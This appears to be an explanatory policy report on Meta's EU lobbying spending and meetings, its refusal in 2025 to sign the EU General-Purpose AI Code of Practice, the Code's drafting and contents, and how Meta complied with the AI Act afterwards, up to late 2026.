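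Some of those newcomers were AI companies opening offices in Brussels, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI. Others may have been lobbying for years without registering. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) puts the number of registered organisations in the sector at 733, up from 565 in 2023, though the groups' own 2023 release counted 651. The article attributes the growth partly to the Commission's new transparency rules.

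Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*, makes the same point about the Register as a whole. The Register gained 4,112 organisations in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years. An organisation that lobbied before but registered only in 2025 raises its sector's declared total even if its spending has not increased.

The total also counts some money twice. It includes spending by trade associations such as DigitalEurope, whose members declare part of their fees as their own lobbying costs. The Register's rules deliberately allow this to avoid understating each organisation's spending. Neither problem explains the increase in Meta's own figure, because the company has been registered since 2012.

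The study also counted the five largest companies' published meetings in the first half of 2025, which Marinescu reports:

| | With the Commission | With members of the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 |
| Google | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 |
| Total given by the study | 146 | 232 |

The columns add up to 170 and 240, more than the totals, presumably because several companies attended some of the meetings together. AI was the most common subject at the Commission, with 58 of the 146 meetings. Those 58 cover all five companies, and there is no published figure for Meta alone. Meta's 27 meetings are not comparable with its earlier totals because of the 2025 rules.

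Of the five companies, Meta had the most meetings with members of the European Parliament but the fewest with the Commission. Aura Salla, a former Meta lobbyist, was one of the three members who met the companies most often. The Code was the Commission's project and Parliament had no vote on it, so the 63 Parliament meetings are a poor measure of how hard Meta lobbied on the Code.

Marinescu also reports that Meta spends €1.5 million a year on outside support such as consultancies and lobby groups. This is close to the middle of the range for its consultants in 2023, so it is probably the same item in a later year rather than additional spending.

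### Why there is no figure for AI

Meta's entry for 2023 lists more than 50 EU laws, proposals and other initiatives that it tried to influence. The AI Act comes first, and the list also includes data protection, child sexual abuse material, crypto-assets, corporate taxation and batteries. Companies on the Register declare a single cost figure for all their lobbying, so there is no official figure for what Meta spent on the AI Act or the Code. The staff numbers are not broken down by subject either.

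The consultancies' own entries are the most likely source of a partial answer. Consultancies must give a fee band for each client and name the EU files they worked on for that client. If a firm listed only the AI Act for Meta, its whole fee would be spending on AI lobbying, though the amount would be small. If it listed several files, the fee could not be divided among them.

Meta's declared totals also do not show the cost of individual campaigns separately. LobbyControl writes that Meta coordinated "EU needs AI", an open letter published in September 2024, and that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. If that is right, Meta's costs for the campaign belong in its 2024 total.

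The timing of the increases doesn't show whether AI lobbying caused them. The largest increase in the table, from €5.5 million to €8 million, probably falls between the 2020 and 2022 financial years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in that period, but the EU was also negotiating the DSA and the DMA, which affected Meta's existing business much more directly.

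## Why Meta refused the Code of Practice, and what followed

Kaplan announced Meta's refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code. One of his complaints was that the Code goes far beyond the AI Act, which readers can check because both texts are public.

### What the Code contains

The Code has three chapters, each tied to duties that the AI Act imposes whether or not a company signs.

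| Chapter | Who it is for | Duty in the AI Act | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All GPAI providers | Article 53: document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it | A standard documentation form |
| Copyright | All GPAI providers | Article 53: have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No pirated training material, respect for opt-outs, steps against infringing output, a contact point for complaints |
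| Safety and Security | Providers of the most advanced models | Article 55: evaluate models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model | A written framework for managing risk, applied before and after release |

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), a company that signs this chapter must identify a model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before releasing the model. Four kinds of risk need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

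Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission then concentrates on whether the company keeps to the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But keeping to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

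### Who wrote it

The Commission appointed 13 experts, who began work in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. They released a second draft in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

The companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025, found that 15 American companies, including Meta, made up nearly half the invitation list. Other participants could not attend these workshops. In the larger meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on each other's, but they could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their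 own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to model providers. But separate talks with the companies that have to follow the rules are not improper in themselves, and the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati made the more serious accusation that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

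### Meta's objections to the drafts

In early 2025 Meta wrote a confidential lobbying paper on the second draft of the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" and warned that it could seriously damage European innovation in AI. Neither complaint identifies a measure that Meta wanted to remove. The overreach argument was common in the industry. In early January eight digital lobby groups had told the Commission that the Code would add requirements outside the scope of the Act, according to Agence Europe.

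At Meta's event in Brussels on 4 February, Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source AI models. At the time, Meta released its main models openly, letting anyone download their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties in Article 53, but not if they pose systemic risk. At least some of the hurdles for Meta's largest models therefore came from the Act itself.

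Ania Helseth, who works on AI policy for Meta in Brussels, explained the company's thinking more fully in an interview for Hogan Lovells' *HL Influencers*, recorded after April 2025 but before the final Code came out. She said negotiators had added the GPAI rules to the Act almost at the last moment, without time to consider the consequences. In her view, the law had started with high-risk uses of AI and ended up covering models that help people write emails. She wanted a pause, then a discussion of which provisions were needed at all.

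Helseth would not give Meta's position on the Code before seeing the final draft, but she criticised the drafting process. Many kinds of organisation were helping to draft it, she said, "but ultimately the rules are just for you, right?" She also said it was increasingly hard to be heard, though Meta's place on the list for the provider workshops weakens that complaint. Her point about who the rules are for is stronger, since AI companies bear the cost of compliance, but the people affected by AI models also have an interest in how companies test them.

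### The opposite charge

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in their April report that the companies had already weakened the Code. Their best evidence is that Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the list of risks that companies must check for to an optional list, and the third draft made that change.

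The third draft also softened the copyright measures. An earlier draft required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others, but under the third they only had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". An unsigned industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, had recommended making such checks subject to "reasonable efforts". The paper, which is in the German parliament's lobbying register, contains nothing that links it to Meta.

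The identical requests and matching edits make industry influence likely, but the sequence does not prove that lobbying caused these changes, because the drafters may have had their own reasons. Google later wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the initial one. There is much less evidence about Meta. The report quotes Meta's general complaint about overreach but does not trace any particular edit to it.

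The two groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of the consultants was the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose corporate members include Meta, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. In June 2025 the groups said they would take the alleged conflict of interest to the European Ombudsman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, but there is no evidence that they shaped the text in Meta's favour.

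### The statement of 18 July 2025

ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes most of Kaplan's short post. He wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," then gave four reasons for not signing.

**The Code creates legal uncertainty.** Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without explaining how, so following the Code should give a company a clearer idea of what the Commission expects. But parts of the Code are also unclear. Measure 8.1 requires companies to divide up responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of how to interpret this and two related measures. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here".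 This partly supports Kaplan's complaint, although refusing to sign leaves Meta with the Act's even vaguer wording.

**The Code goes far beyond the scope of the Act.** Kaplan gave no examples, but three measures are plausible candidates:

- *Outside evaluators.* Companies may have to bring them in when a model poses greater risks than those already on the EU market. Article 55 requires evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, but does not say who must carry them out. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, mention both internal and independent external testing. The Code therefore turns an option into a requirement in some cases.
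- *Responsibility for risk inside the company.* Article 55 does not cover how a company divides up the work. The recitals do, however, give "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to manage systemic risk, so Measure 8.1 has a clear basis in the Act.
- *Copyright complaints and infringing output.* Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and specifically for respecting opt-outs from the use of copyrighted works. It mentions neither a complaints procedure nor what a model produces. Both could form part of a copyright policy, but this is where Meta's case is strongest.

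Article 56 weakens the complaint in all three cases. It requires the AI Office to aim for a code that covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. A code that only repeated the Act would not have met that aim. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter describe it as one way to comply with existing duties. Some of the Code's requirements are new, but the claim that they go "far beyond" the Act is an exaggeration.

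CCIA, one of Meta's trade associations, made the narrower complaint that the final Code imposed "a disproportionate burden" (CCIA Europe, *AI Act*, 2025). This is a better argument than the one about scope, because a measure can be within the scope of the Act and still impose a burden that its benefits don't justify.

Kaplan wrote that the Code would "throttle the development and deployment" of the most advanced AI models in Europe and stunt European companies that build on them. He offered no figures for this prediction. Meta's next big model, Muse Spark, is one small test of it. Meta released the model on 8 April 2026, eight months after the GPAI duties began, and gives the same date for its arrival on the EU market. The Act did not delay that model, but the release shows little about the Code's own effect because Meta had not signed it.

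To support Meta's refusal, Kaplan cited a letter in which more than 40 of Europe's largest companies asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on applying the AI Act. A company could want that pause and still sign the Code. ITPro lists Google among the companies that called for a two-year delay that month, and Google later signed.

### What the other companies did

Before Meta refused, OpenAI and Mistral had both said they would sign. OpenAI asked for the rules to be as simple as possible for smaller European companies. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters it was "likely we will sign" and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with the industry, according to Hello Partner's *Meta refuses to sign EU AI Code of Practice in shocking statement* (2025). Microsoft and Anthropic both signed.

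Google shared much of Meta's worry but announced on 30 July that it would sign, while warning that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta could have done the same. The Commission had already made clear that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports. If Meta objected only to the copyright, or only to the safety chapter, it could have signed the other two. Its decision to reject all three suggests a wider objection to the Code or the Act, but Kaplan did not explain why Meta ruled out signing in part.

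The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories plus xAI. The Commission does not explain the difference. Companies can join or withdraw at any time, so Meta could still sign.

### What refusal changes

Meta has the same legal duties as companies that signed the Code, but it must show in a different way that it meets them. Article 53 requires a company outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, the company must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the Code.

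That suggestion partly supports Meta's worry about overreach. If the AI Office measures everyone against the Code, the Code's contents matter even to a company that rejected it. But a gap analysis is only an example of how to show compliance, and a company can argue that a different method works just as well.

Companies outside the Code may also face more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. The office can now enforce these requests with fines and can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when those talks fail.

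### Meta's 2026 models

Meta has not changed its position on the Code. It did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, as *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported on 1 August 2026. Labelling content is a much narrower commitment than letting outsiders evaluate a model, so De Biase goes too far in concluding that Meta now accepts the European approach.

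The training-data summary that Article 53 requires for each model is the clearest public sign of how Meta complies without the Code. Companies must fill in the AI Office's template whether or not they have signed. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, updated on 8 July, reports that Meta used more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It also lists posts from Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's AI as training data. Meta answers "No" to the question of whether it has signed the Code.

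The next question is how Meta respected copyright holders' opt-outs. Meta replies that its policy is to provide information about its web crawlers (the programs that collect pages) on its website for developers. It refers to the same site when asked for the main internet domains it collected from. The summary therefore offers little evidence of the alternative copyright measures that a company outside the Code is supposed to have.

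Many signatories do no better. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading how informative these summaries are, though not whether they break the law. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, uses this method and gives Muse Spark a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the same grades, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+. The tracker also lists 46 models for which its researchers could find no summary. None is Meta's, but several belong to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

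There is less information about the safety duties. Meta published a report on Muse Spark's catastrophic risks, according to PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, an AI-generated summary. Early tests pointed to high chemical and biological risks, and Meta said it had added several layers of safeguards before release. It is not publicly known whether Meta has given the AI Office a gap analysis.

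Kaplan's early objection about open-source models is also somewhat weaker now, because Meta kept the first Muse Spark closed. In September 2026, Meta still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about version 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

No AI Office case against Meta over its GPAI duties is publicly known. The Office is looking into the training-data summaries of AI companies in general, according to a Euractiv report cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The Office has limited staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

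Businesses got part of the pause they had wanted, but it did not cover Meta's duties as a GPAI provider. Member states gave final approval to the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, on 29 June 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026). GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Enforcement of the GPAI rules began on schedule in August 2026. In April, while the EU was still working on its wider package of digital reforms, Meta had told the EU's data protection supervisor that it supported more simplification, according to the EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026).

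Meta has continued to bring AI products to Europe. According to *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU release of Muse, a personal AI agent. Meta announced the launch a week later in *Meet Muse* (2026).
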